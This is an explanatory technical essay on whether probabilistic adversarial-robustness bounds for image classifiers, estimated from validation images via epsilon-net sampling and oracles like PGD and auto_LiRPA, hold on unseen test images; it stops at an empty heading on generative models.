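# Whether Robustness Bounds Estimated on Validation Images Hold on Test Images

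## What a robustness estimate claims about images not yet seen

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an image classifier's answer stays the same when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the image. Evaluators measure it because neural networks, which do most image classification today, often lack it. A change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Evaluators measure robustness on a finite set of images, but a hospital or a carmaker cares about images that nobody has taken yet. Extending the estimate to those images requires a statistical argument that can fail at several steps.

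### Confidence, distance and the robustness radius

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel brightnesses and returns one score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Most classifiers then convert the scores with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The softmax value of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence (κ), a number between 0 and 1. Confidence need not match how often the classifier is right, even though it looks like a probability.

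An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels, within some size limit, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The usual measure of size is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel, so changing one pixel by 0.03 counts as equal in size to changing every pixel by 0.03. The robustness radius (ρ) of an image is the distance to the nearest perturbed version that the classifier labels differently.

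A two-pixel image shows how these quantities are related. Suppose the left pixel has brightness 0.6 and the right pixel 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. A toy classifier has two classes, "left is brighter" and "right is brighter", and scores each at four times the brightness of its pixel. The scores are 2.4 and 1.2, so the classifier predicts "left" with a confidence of about 0.77. The smallest change that can flip this prediction darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one by the same amount. When that amount is 0.15, both pixels reach 0.45 and the scores tie, so the robustness radius is 0.15. If the scores were eight times the brightness instead of four, the confidence would rise to about 0.92, but the radius would still be 0.15.

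So the same confidence can correspond to different robustness in different classifiers. Within a single classifier, robustness tends to rise with confidence, since a bigger lead for the predicted class generally takes a larger perturbation to overturn. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) relies on that tendency when it states a separate bound on the radius for each level of confidence.

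Unlike the robustness radius, the related quantity of robust accuracy depends on the true label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. A cat photo that the classifier labels as a dog can therefore have a large radius and still count as a failure in robust accuracy.

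### Three claims that sound alike

The sentence "this classifier is robust to changes of 0.03" could be about one image, meaning that no perturbation of that image up to 0.03 changes the predicted label. This claim involves no statistics. An evaluator tests it with a robustness oracle, which is any attack or verification tool that measures the robustness radius of one image. Verification tools can prove the claim, but the problem is hard enough that they scale poorly to large networks. Attacks can only refute it. If an attack finds a label change at 0.05, the radius is at most 0.05, but the attack may have missed a closer change.

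The sentence could also be about a share of a sample. In that case, the evaluator runs the oracle on every image in a set and counts the results. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the simplest formula, which assigns each image in an independent validation sample 1 if some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label and 0 otherwise, then takes the average. Leaderboard scores are also shares of a sample. In an early edition of their leaderboard, Croce and colleagues listed a top classifier with 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) per pixel. Leaving aside what the attacks may have missed, these scores are facts about the pictures tested.

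Or the sentence could be about an image that nobody has looked at: a new image from the same source will, with some stated probability, have a radius of at least 0.03. Blohm and colleagues give this claim a precise form. For a confidence level κ and a radius ρ, they want

Pr(radius of X < ρ, given that the confidence of X ≥ κ) < a permitted rate,

where X is a fresh random image. In their runs with an attack as the oracle, the permitted rate was 1%. The restriction to confident predictions is there for a good reason. As they point out, a classifier that was robust at every conceivable input would have to give the same answer everywhere, because any boundary between two labels has inputs sitting right next to it.

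Only this last claim, the prediction about new images, can fail on held-out data. A fragile new photo does not invalidate a proof about an old photo or change the count on the old sample. People routinely infer the prediction from the count. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, the thesis behind the same line of work, remarks that benchmark evaluations commonly give little thought to whether the dataset represents the network's behaviour as a whole. The inference is often legitimate, but it requires an assumption about where the new images come from, and the count does not include one.

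*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "probabilistic robustness" for a different quantity, the chance that a prediction stays correct when random noise, rather than a worst-case attack, perturbs one given image. In the claim about new images, the image is random, and the perturbation is still the worst one that the oracle can find.

### Why a valid guarantee leaves room for violations

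The standard precaution is to divide the data into three splits. The classifier learns from the training split. The evaluator computes the bound from the validation split, which contains images unused in training. The test split is used only to check the bound. A violation is a test image whose robustness radius lies below the bound.

Training images are unsuitable for computing the bound because the classifier has already adapted to them. Adversarial training, the most common way to make a network robust, attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that this method overfits significantly, so robustness measured on training images overstates how robust the network is on new ones.

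The argument from validation images to new ones rests on independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sampling. "Identically distributed" means that every image comes from the same source with the same probabilities. "Independent" means that drawing one image gives the evaluator no information about which comes next. Twenty frames from one video would not be independent, even if the video was chosen at random. The distribution can be unknown, as is usual in "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory, from which this work borrows its vocabulary. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) also assumes an unknown distribution over labelled images and a known set of allowed perturbations for each image.

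In that phrase, "approximately" refers to the permitted rate of violations. If 10,000 test images all pass the confidence level and the permitted rate is 1%, the guarantee leads one to expect fewer than 100 violations. "Probably" refers to δ, the permitted probability that the sampling procedure yields an invalid guarantee. Blohm and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so up to one validation sample in a hundred may, by chance, produce a wrong bound. The theory does not specify how wrong that bound could be, and Blohm lists the interpretation of δ among the matters his thesis leaves open.

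A little symmetry argument shows how natural violations are. Suppose an evaluator measures 10,000 validation images and uses the smallest radius among them as the bound. Then she measures 10,000 test images from exactly the same source, with a perfect oracle. The most fragile of all 20,000 images is equally likely to be in either half. So, ignoring ties, there is a 50% chance that at least one test image violates the bound, with no shift and no mistake anywhere. A minimum is a record, and new data breaks records. (The lower-bound curve that Blohm and colleagues use takes a separate minimum for each confidence level, which gives new data more records to break.)

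### What can make a bound fail

Sometimes violations are more frequent than the guarantee allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provides a useful model for explaining why. It divides the drop in ordinary accuracy between an old test set and a new one into three parts: an adaptivity gap, which arises because researchers tuned their methods to the old test set; a distribution gap, which arises from systematic differences in how the two sets were created; and random sampling error. A robustness bound needs a longer list because estimating it involves an extra sampling step and a measuring tool that can be inaccurate.

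By chance, the validation sample may lack fragile images, which makes the bound too high, or the test sample may have too many of them. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way, but a guarantee for confident predictions can rest on far fewer images. In their attack-based runs, Blohm and colleagues state bounds at confidence levels that as few as 1% of images may reach, or roughly 100 of the 10,000 test images. Two violations among those 100 make a rate of 2%. If the true rate were 0.9%, which is within the guarantee, and the images were independent, two or more violations would still occur more than one time in five.

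The sampling is also approximate, because the images are drawn from a stand-in for the true distribution. The attack-based runs required 989,534 draws, far more than the number of images in any held-out split of a standard dataset. Blohm and colleagues therefore drew the same validation images repeatedly and added random noise to each copy. Strictly, the theorem then covers noisy copies of those particular images, whereas the test images are clean and new. Blohm says explicitly that he does not claim such samples are truly i.i.d.

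The most familiar reason to doubt a robustness estimate is reuse of the data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the significance test. Similarly, an evaluator who tries many classifiers or attack settings and keeps whichever looks best on the test images no longer has a fair test. This may matter less in practice than the warnings suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, where contestants had repeatedly checked their progress against the same held-out data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, those were ordinary prediction contests, and a bound that depends on a handful of extreme images might be more sensitive to reuse.

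The oracle may also behave differently on the two samples. Croce and colleagues warn that an attack with a poor step size or too few steps makes a network look more robust than it is. If an evaluator runs a weak attack on the validation images and a stronger one on the test images, violations will appear that neither the classifier nor the images caused. Using identical settings removes this problem, but the guarantee still covers only the radius as this oracle measures it. Blohm accepts that a bound from a heuristic attack is a bound against that kind of attack.

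Finally, the two sets of images may come from different distributions. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, use the term dataset shift for the gap between a network's training and operating environments. Even a small shift can lower accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of networks. Newer networks lost less, whereas they would be expected to lose more if years of tuning to the old test set had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the networks are sensitive to even minute natural variations in the data.

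Distribution shift cannot explain why a bound estimated on validation images fails on test images if the two sets come from a random split of one dataset, which is a very common setup. Every image had the same chance of being placed in the test set, so the two sets have the same distribution, though their contents can differ by chance. Attributing the failure to shift requires identifying something that happened besides the random split.

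A bound estimated on validation images can fail on test images because the evaluator added noise only to the validation images. But every validation split gets the same noise, so noise alone cannot explain why the bound from one split fails while the bounds from the others hold. The explanation would have to be specific to that split, such as which images happened to fall into it or the network trained on the remaining images.

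Another answer is that the official test set was never a random split. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed digits from census workers and high-school students in equal parts in both the training and test sets, but used different writers for each set. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that 539 people wrote the 60,000 training digits and 535 other people wrote the test digits. That is about 111 training digits per writer, so a validation split made of a random fifth of the training set will hold around 22 digits from a typical writer, and the network will have trained on that writer's other 89 or so. The test digits are all in handwriting that is new to the network. If that matters for robustness, it should make the validation images look a bit more robust than the test images, and the bound a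 bit too high. The effect may well be tiny, but it has a mechanism that someone could check, unlike a "shift" between two random splits.

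## Computing a lower bound from one sample

The easiest bound to compute is for one radius and one confidence level. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a classifier fails, meaning that it gives a confidence of at least 0.9 to an image whose robustness radius is below 0.03. She draws N independent images, runs the robustness oracle on each and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but she can use the binomial distribution to calculate how large it could plausibly be.

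### One radius and one confidence level

If the true failure rate is q, then N independent images all avoid failure with probability (1 − q)^N. The evaluator wants to rule out every rate of ε or more. At those rates, a clean sample has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, and she needs this to be no more than δ. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ (−ln(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 4.605 and the denominator is 0.000100005, so N is 46,050. After about 46,000 images without a failure, she can put the failure rate below one in 10,000 with 99% confidence. (This is the statistician's confidence: the procedure goes wrong for at most 1% of samples. It has nothing to do with the softmax score.)

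Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest failure rate that a clean sample can rule out, 1 − δ^(1/N). *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to certify simulated dynamical systems. With 2,000 simulations and δ at one in a billion, the lowest failure rate it can certify is 1.03%. With δ = 0.01, it would be 0.23%. A much smaller δ raises the bound only moderately because δ enters only through its logarithm.

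If the sample contains some failures, the evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. For v failures among N images, its upper limit is the largest failure rate at which v or fewer failures would have a probability of at least δ. One failure among 46,050 images raises the limit from 0.0001 to about 0.000144, and the evaluator would need about 66,400 images with a single failure to return it to 0.0001. The lower limit is the smallest rate at which v or more failures would have a probability of at least δ. A two-sided 99% interval uses δ = 0.005 for each limit. Because the method uses the exact binomial distribution, the interval contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, though it is often a little too wide. The usual normal approximation is useless here because with zero failures it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain to be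 zero.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator fixed the radius and confidence level before drawing the sample. Dietrich and colleagues likewise require the object they test to be fixed before sampling, and they draw fresh samples for the final check. An evaluator who searches her sample for a radius and confidence level with no failures, then applies the formula to them, violates this assumption.

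If she fixes only the confidence level, however, she can use the smallest radius in the sample as her bound without needing more images. Let t be the radius such that an image is confident and has a radius below t with probability exactly ε. The smallest observed radius can exceed t only if none of the N images is of this kind, which has probability (1 − ε)^N, as before. Blohm proves a general version of this result. The difficulty, then, is getting a bound for every confidence level from the same sample.

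### Covering every confidence level at once

Each image can be plotted as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical axis. For a given κ and ρ, the failures are the points in the lower right corner, where the confidence is at least κ and the radius is below ρ. Blohm and colleagues look for a sample that is an ε-net for these corners, meaning that every corner with a probability of ε or more contains at least one sampled image. With such a sample, any corner that contains no sampled images has a probability below ε. This holds for all corners at once, so the evaluator can choose κ and ρ after looking at the sample.

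(The ε here is a share of images. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use the same letter for the share of perturbations around one image that lead to a wrong label.)

The evaluator first chooses ε, δ and p_min, the smallest share of images that must reach a confidence level for her to state a bound at that level. Blohm and colleagues set ε to 0.0001 and both δ and p_min to 0.01 when they used an attack called PGD as the oracle. With auto_LiRPA, a much slower verification tool, they kept δ the same but relaxed ε to 0.0025 and p_min to 0.05.

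Next she computes the sample size s, the smallest whole number that satisfies

s ≥ (2 ÷ (ε ln 2)) × [ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))].

Since s appears on both sides, she solves for it numerically. In the PGD setting, the factor in front of the bracket is about 28,854. Inside the bracket, ln(2/δ) is 5.30, 2 ln(2s) is 29.00, and the last term is negligible. The product, computed without rounding, gives the published size of 989,534 images. In the auto_LiRPA setting, the factor is about 1,154 and the bracket is 27.41, which gives 31,635 images. The sizes in Blohm's thesis are smaller (670,313 and 21,294) because its values of ε are about 1.44 times as large.

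Estimating the probability of a single corner to within 0.0001, at the same δ, would take about 1.6 billion images by the general Chernoff formula in Blohm's thesis. The ε-net takes a million because it only tests whether a probability is close to zero. It gives no estimate for a corner that contains even one dot.

After drawing the sample (in practice, noisy copies of a smaller set of images), the evaluator measures each image's confidence and radius, which doesn't require true labels.

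Finally, she finds κ_max, the highest confidence at which she may state a bound. She sorts the sample by confidence, from lowest to highest, and takes the image at rank i, the largest whole number below

s(1 − p_min) − √(2s(1 − p_min) ln(2/δ)).

The confidence of that image is κ_max. In the PGD setting, i is 976,416, which leaves 13,118 images above it, or 1.33% of the sample. Exactly 1% would be 9,895 images, so the square root adds a safety margin of more than 3,200. The exact binomial calculation behind the Clopper-Pearson interval would require a margin of only about 250. In the auto_LiRPA setting, where p_min is 5%, 2,147 images remain above κ_max, or 6.8% of the sample.

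### Building the curve from ten images

The lower-bound curve M(κ) is the smallest radius among sampled images with confidence at least κ. The table shows ten invented images, sorted from lowest to highest confidence. Each entry in the last column is the smallest radius in that row and the rows below it, so the column can be filled in from the bottom up.

| Confidence | Radius | Smallest radius at this confidence or above |
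|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| 0.55 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.62 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.78 | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 0.90 | 0.071 | 0.060 |
| 0.95 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.99 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

Suppose κ_max is 0.90, which is also an invented value because ten images are too few for the formula to give a valid rank. The curve is then 0.010 for confidences up to 0.35, 0.016 up to 0.55, 0.030 up to 0.70, 0.038 up to 0.84 and 0.060 up to 0.90, and it is undefined above 0.90. It takes five distinct values, so |M| = 5. The bound at a confidence of 0.80 is 0.038, the smallest radius among the images with confidences of 0.84 and above.

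Images with a confidence above κ_max still count towards the minimum. The value 0.060 at the top of the curve is the radius of the image with a confidence of 0.95. The pseudocode that Blohm and colleagues print skips such images, so on these ten it would give 0.071 at a confidence of 0.90, which is larger than that image's radius. Following the definition instead avoids this error.

If the image at 0.99 had a radius of 0.005, the bound would drop to 0.005 at every confidence level, because that image belongs to every group. A low-confidence image with a small radius would affect only the left end of the curve.

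### The conditional guarantee and its proof

The main theorem of Blohm and colleagues covers a sample of independent images from the true distribution, of at least the size given by the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every radius ρ and every confidence κ up to κ_max. If no sampled image has a confidence of at least κ and a radius below ρ, then

Pr(radius of X < ρ, given that the confidence of X ≥ κ) < ε/p_min.

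Setting ρ = M(κ) always meets the condition, because no sampled image lies below the minimum. The permitted rate is 1% (0.0001/0.01) in the PGD setting and 5% (0.0025/0.05) in the auto_LiRPA setting.

The division comes from the definition of conditional probability. An empty corner shows that fewer than ε of all images are both confident and fragile. Dividing by the share of confident images gives the rate among them, and that share is at least p_min for confidence thresholds up to κ_max. The sample may fail by chance to be an ε-net, or the estimate of κ_max may be too high. Each failure is allowed a probability of δ/2, which is why the formulas contain 2/δ.

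The rate ε/p_min is a worst case that matters mainly near κ_max. At a confidence level that 90% of images reach, the rate is below 0.0001/0.9, or about 0.011%, by the same argument.

The remaining step is to show that a random sample of this size is very probably an ε-net. Blohm and colleagues adapt a textbook proof that uses double sampling. If the sample of 989,534 images misses a corner whose probability is at least ε, then a second, hypothetical sample of the same size should have about 99 or more images in that corner, and it will almost certainly have at least 50. So a missed corner nearly always produces a lopsided pair of samples, with none of the corner's images in the real sample and 50 or more in the hypothetical one.

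Such a lopsided pair is very unlikely. If we shuffle the two samples together and deal them out again at random, each image in the corner has about an even chance of landing in either half. The chance that they all land in the imaginary half is therefore roughly that of getting 50 heads in a row. The proof's slightly more careful count gives 1.3 × 10^−15 for one corner.

There are infinitely many corners, but most of them select exactly the same images as some other corner. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the corners can select at most (2s)², or about 3.9 × 10^12, different subsets of the 2s images in the two samples. Multiplying this number by 1.3 × 10^−15 gives 0.005, the half of δ reserved for this part.

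The proof shows that 989,534 images are enough, but not that the evaluator needs that many. She would need only about 99,000 if she fixed 100 confidence levels in advance and applied the simple binomial bound to each, allowing a hundredth of 0.005 for each level. Between two levels, she would use the bound from the lower one, which is still valid because the curve never falls as confidence rises. The resulting curve would be coarser and κ_max slightly lower, but that seems like a good trade if her oracle is slow. With the ε-net, she doesn't have to fix the levels in advance, and she gets the finest curve that the sample supports.

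### Why the size of the images does not matter

The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the corners, the largest number of dots from which corners can pick out every possible subset. Corners can do this for two dots, such as one with confidence 0.5 and radius 0.02 and another with confidence 0.9 and radius 0.06. One corner contains only the first dot, another contains only the second, and others contain both or neither. No set of three dots works, because any corner that contains both the least confident dot and the dot with the largest radius must also contain the remaining dot.

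Each image is represented by only two numbers, its confidence and its radius, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels. It is the same for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixel values, as for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The number of classes and the design of the network don't affect the sample size either, but they do affect the computing time, because each run of the oracle takes longer on a larger network.

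Blohm extends the theorem to bounds that depend on other measured properties as well as confidence. These bounds need larger samples because each additional threshold raises the VC dimension by one. With one more threshold, the PGD setting would require about 1.44 million images.

Blohm's colleagues had earlier covered the space of images itself, using balls instead of corners. Blohm explains that this was less useful because it is little use to know that a ball of images has a low probability unless the ball has some meaning. An empty corner plainly means that confident but fragile images are rare.

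### The guarantee for the whole curve

The conditional guarantee compares a whole group of images with one bound. An evaluator may also want to compare each new image with the bound for its own confidence. For that, Blohm and colleagues prove that, whenever the sample is an ε-net,

Pr(radius of X < M(confidence of X)) < |M| × ε.

Each step of the curve is the top of one empty corner, and together these corners cover everything below the curve. Each has a probability below ε, so the total is below |M| × ε. In the ten-image example, five corners cover the area. (Images with confidences above κ_max do not count, because they have no bound to violate.)

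In the published experiments, the curves had between 3 and 60 steps. With ε = 0.0001, fewer than 0.6% of new images should fall below a curve with 60 steps. Rounding the radii down reduces the number of steps and keeps the guarantee valid. Rounding the ten-image curve down to two decimal places leaves only the values 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06. This reduces the limit from 5ε to 3ε but also lowers the curve in two places.

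Blohm proposes using the curve to look up a bound on an image's radius from its confidence, which takes one run of the network and no run of the oracle. But he also warns that a bound for images with confidence at least κ is not a bound for images with confidence exactly κ. If robustness rises with confidence, the images right at the threshold are the least robust in their group, and the more robust images above them lower the group's failure rate.

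The value of ε limits how large a group of fragile images the guarantee can miss. In the PGD setting, a narrow band of confidences containing fewer than one in 10,000 images could consist entirely of fragile images without violating the conditional guarantee. In the auto_LiRPA setting, the band could contain almost one image in 400. That may not matter to someone who cares about the overall failure rate, but it would matter a lot to someone whose images all fall in that band. Blohm notes that a bound for images at exactly one confidence would require other tools, such as density estimation.

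Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also replace a computationally heavy robustness check with a score that takes little compute. They fix the perturbation size and use held-out images to set a threshold on the score. The simplest score they mention is the classifier's confidence. The threshold limits how often, on average, the method approves an image whose label a perturbation has flipped. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they set this limit at 5%. Their method approved 56% of images with one pass through the network per check, while the full certificate approved 70% with 1,950 passes.

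The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the failure rate can exceed the limit for an unlucky set, and no δ bounds how often that happens. An average guarantee needs less data. Under the basic formula behind it, 9,999 held-out images without a failure are enough to guarantee an average failure rate of at most one in 10,000, while 99% confidence in that limit requires 46,050.

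### How the oracle affects the bound

Measuring confidence takes one pass through the network, but measuring the radius is much harder. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) points out that a single query shows whether a classifier gets a labelled image wrong, whereas finding out whether a small perturbation would change its answer may take many more. For some simple families of classifiers, the paper shows that no fixed number of queries is enough. In practice, the radius on the chart is therefore an approximation, and what the bound means depends on whether that approximation is too high or too low.

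Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image in small steps. Each step uses the network's gradients to favour a different class, while keeping the image within the allowed distance and the valid range of pixel values. Blohm and colleagues record the L-infinity distance at which the label first changes, and they use unusually small steps to measure it finely. On CIFAR-10, each step is 0.1/256 and the attack may take up to 500 steps, compared with the usual 10 to 20.

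PGD follows a single path away from the image, so it can miss a closer label change, as any attack can. The recorded radii can therefore be too high, which makes the curve too high as well. A better attack could then find radii below the curve for more images than the permitted rate allows.

The tool auto_LiRPA makes the opposite error, underestimating how far an image can be perturbed before its prediction changes. Given an image and a distance, it calculates limits on the scores that the network could give any perturbed image within that distance. If no other class can overtake the predicted one within those limits, the prediction cannot change within that distance. A binary search then looks for the largest distance that passes this check.

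The calculated limits are looser than the true ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this kind of relaxation may include activations that no real input could produce, but must never leave out any that a real input could. A pass therefore proves robustness, while a failure may only mean that the limits were too loose. Zargarbashi and colleagues call such a certificate sound but not complete. For the same reason, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes certified robust accuracy as a lower bound on robust accuracy.

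An understated radius makes the curve lower than it could be. But any image whose true radius lies below the curve also has an auto_LiRPA radius below it, so the guarantee that auto_LiRPA radii fall below the curve at no more than the permitted rate also holds for true radii. This argument does not work for PGD.

On the same small MNIST network with standard training, however, the verification tool auto_LiRPA was more than a thousand times slower per image than PGD. An average run took 8.3 minutes for 31,635 images with auto_LiRPA and 0.2 minutes for 989,534 images with PGD. The published guarantee for auto_LiRPA therefore permits a failure rate of 5% instead of 1%. A third tool, Marabou, can search exhaustively for a label change within a given distance, but it was too slow for Blohm and colleagues to use in their repeated experiments.

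Running both PGD and auto_LiRPA on the same sample gives two curves, with the curve from a perfect oracle between them. The choice of oracle makes little difference when the two curves are close. If they are far apart, either PGD is missing close label changes or the limits from auto_LiRPA are loose, and the curves alone do not show which.

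## Drawing the sample when only a finite dataset exists

The theorem requires 989,534 independent images in the PGD setting, far more than a validation split contains. Blohm and colleagues train each network on 80% of the official training set and keep the other 20% for the bound, which gives them 12,000 images for MNIST or 10,000 for CIFAR-10. To reach the required number, they draw images from this split at random with replacement and add random noise to every pixel of each draw.

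The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 8/256, or about 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. About two-thirds of the pixel values change by less than that. The largest of the 3,072 changes in a CIFAR-10 image will usually be a little over 0.1, more than three times the limit RobustBench sets for an attacker. But random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same size, because an attacker chooses the direction of every change.

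### What a million draws contain

Dividing the draws by the number of images gives an average of 82 noisy copies of each MNIST digit and 99 of each CIFAR-10 picture. In his thesis, Blohm holds out 16% of the training data and makes 670,313 draws, or 70 to 84 copies per image. The auto_LiRPA runs use an average of 2.6 copies per digit, so by chance they should miss about 860 of the 12,000 digits.

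Once the split is fixed, the draws are independent, so the theorem holds for noisy copies of these images. Each CIFAR-10 image has a one in 10,000 chance of being drawn, which happens to equal ε, so the million draws describe the noisy copies down to the level of a single source image. But drawing another million would add no information about images outside the split.

Suppose that one real picture in 10,000 belongs to some rare, fragile kind, such as white cats on snow. A random split of 10,000 pictures contains none of them with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For an equally rare kind of digit and a split of 12,000 MNIST digits, the probability is 30%. If the split has no white cat on snow, neither do the million noisy copies, because adding noise to other pictures doesn't produce one. A million independent pictures would almost certainly include about a hundred. The 1% failure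 probability allowed by δ covers only the random draws from the split, not the 37% chance that the split itself contains no white cats on snow.

How much the copies add depends on how far apart they lie on the chart of confidence and radius. For a linear classifier that gives every pixel equal weight, the noise in different pixels mostly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the radius among copies of one image is roughly 0.031 divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, or 0.0011 for MNIST and 0.0006 for CIFAR-10. The 99 copies would nearly coincide, and the bound would be about as reliable as one from 10,000 images. Neural networks are not linear, so their copies may spread out more. But a wider spread would only show how the network responds to noise, not how it responds to images missing from the split.

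### How noise can move the curve

The lower-bound curve is a minimum, and 99 copies of each image provide many chances for an unusually low radius. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the clean image has a radius of 0.15 and a confidence of 0.77. Noise of the published size gives the radius a standard deviation of 0.022, so the least robust of 99 copies would typically have a radius of about 0.095.

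That alone does not make the bound too low, because the copy's confidence also drops, to about 0.68. In this toy classifier, the radius and the confidence always change together, so a real image with a confidence of 0.68 would also have a radius of 0.095. The curve becomes too low only if noisy copies have smaller radii than real images with the same confidence, which could easily happen in a network trained without noise.

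Noise can also make the curve too high. For example, a clean picture might have a confidence of 0.95 and a radius of 0.01, and noise might lower the confidence of its copies to about 0.85 without changing their radii. The copies would then lower the curve only at confidences up to 0.85. The bound at 0.95 may be well above 0.01, in which case a similar clean picture in the test split would violate it. The curve can also be too high if a picture lies in a small pocket of images that share its label. The picture has a tiny radius, but most of its noisy copies may land outside the pocket, where the radius is larger.

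One curve can have both errors at different confidence levels. A bound that is too high is the more serious error because it may be false, while one that is too low is only less useful.

### What a good fit to the test images shows

Blohm defends this simple method because its bounds fit the unseen test images very well. In the later paper, 211 of 230 runs were consistent with the guarantee. This defence is reasonable because evaluators can test a bound directly on clean test images, however they arrived at it.

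10,000 test images cannot confirm the precision that a million independent images would have provided. Counting violations can only show that a curve is too high, since a curve that is much too low will pass this check every time. Blohm's plots help rule out a curve that is much too low, because they show the curve running close beneath the least robust test images.

If a curve is drawn from 10,000 clean validation images with no noise, the expected number of violations among 10,000 test images from the same source is about the number of steps in the curve. A new image violates the curve only if it would form a step of the curve drawn from all 10,001 images. Each step belongs to one image, and any of the 10,001 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that a given test image violates the curve is the number of steps divided by 10,001.

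For the MNIST network with standard training and PGD as the oracle, Blohm and colleagues report curves with 38 to 46 steps and at most two violations in any of the 25 runs. A curve from clean digits might have fewer steps, but it would need very few to produce so few violations, so the noisy copies probably lowered these curves. The violation count doesn't show whether the copies were useful substitutes for missing digits or just more fragile than real ones.

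The ResNet20 network with standard training on CIFAR-10 looks different. Its curves had three steps, and the worst of its 25 runs had eight violations. Ten thousand clean images could produce a worst run like that by ordinary chance, so the other 980,000 draws may have contributed almost nothing for this network.

### Clean images and a weaker guarantee

The simplest alternative is to measure each validation image once, without noise, and accept a larger ε. With 10,000 images and the same δ, the sample-size formula gives ε = 0.0072, 72 times the published value. An evaluator who fixes 100 confidence levels in advance and uses the simple binomial bound gets ε = 0.00099. The table shows the failure rates that these values permit among confident predictions.

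| Share of images that reach the confidence level | 989,534 draws, if they were independent real images | 10,000 clean images, every level | 10,000 clean images, 100 preset levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 72% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 0.025% | 1.8% | 0.25% |

The guarantee that covers every level is nearly useless at high confidence. The version with preset levels is much better, permitting a failure rate of 1% at any level that at least a tenth of the images reach. For auto_LiRPA, 12,000 clean digits give an ε of 0.0008, so the permitted rate at levels that 5% of images reach is 1.7%, compared with 5% under the published setting. The evaluator also runs the oracle only 12,000 times instead of 31,635. The levels should be close together where most of the confidences lie. The evaluator can use the training images to choose them, since a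 poor choice makes the curve coarser but not invalid.

This method assumes that the images in the dataset are independent draws from the source of interest. MNIST fits this assumption poorly, because a typical writer contributed about 22 of the digits in the split. If the assumption fails badly, the test images should show too many violations, and the evaluator will know that noise was not the cause.

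I expect most evaluators to be better off with clean images unless they need a bound for the most confident few percent of predictions.

### Programs that draw characters

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the dataset with a probabilistic program that makes a series of random choices to produce an image of a requested class. Experts design the program's structure, and a fitting procedure sets the probabilities of its choices to match a set of examples. The program should concentrate on images that people would find meaningful, avoid those near the boundaries between true classes, and produce large samples with little computation.

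One test used a published program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes, imitating the Omniglot collection. Each run produces a new character, so there is no shortage of independent images. But measuring the classifier's robustness on them is slow, and the largest sample in the comparison had 800 characters. For about 95% of those characters, the classifier changed its answer for at most one in 100,000 random perturbations.

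Over 30 repetitions, that percentage had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. This measures random variation between samples rather than how well the program imitates people, so a program that never produced a shaky character would give equally stable results. Li and colleagues prove their error bounds for the program's own distribution, so an evaluator would have to check for this kind of error by measuring real characters not used to fit the program. If the real characters are more fragile, the program is leaving something out. The method also assumes that someone can write down how the images arise, which is plausible for handwriting but much harder for photographs.

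### Images from generative models

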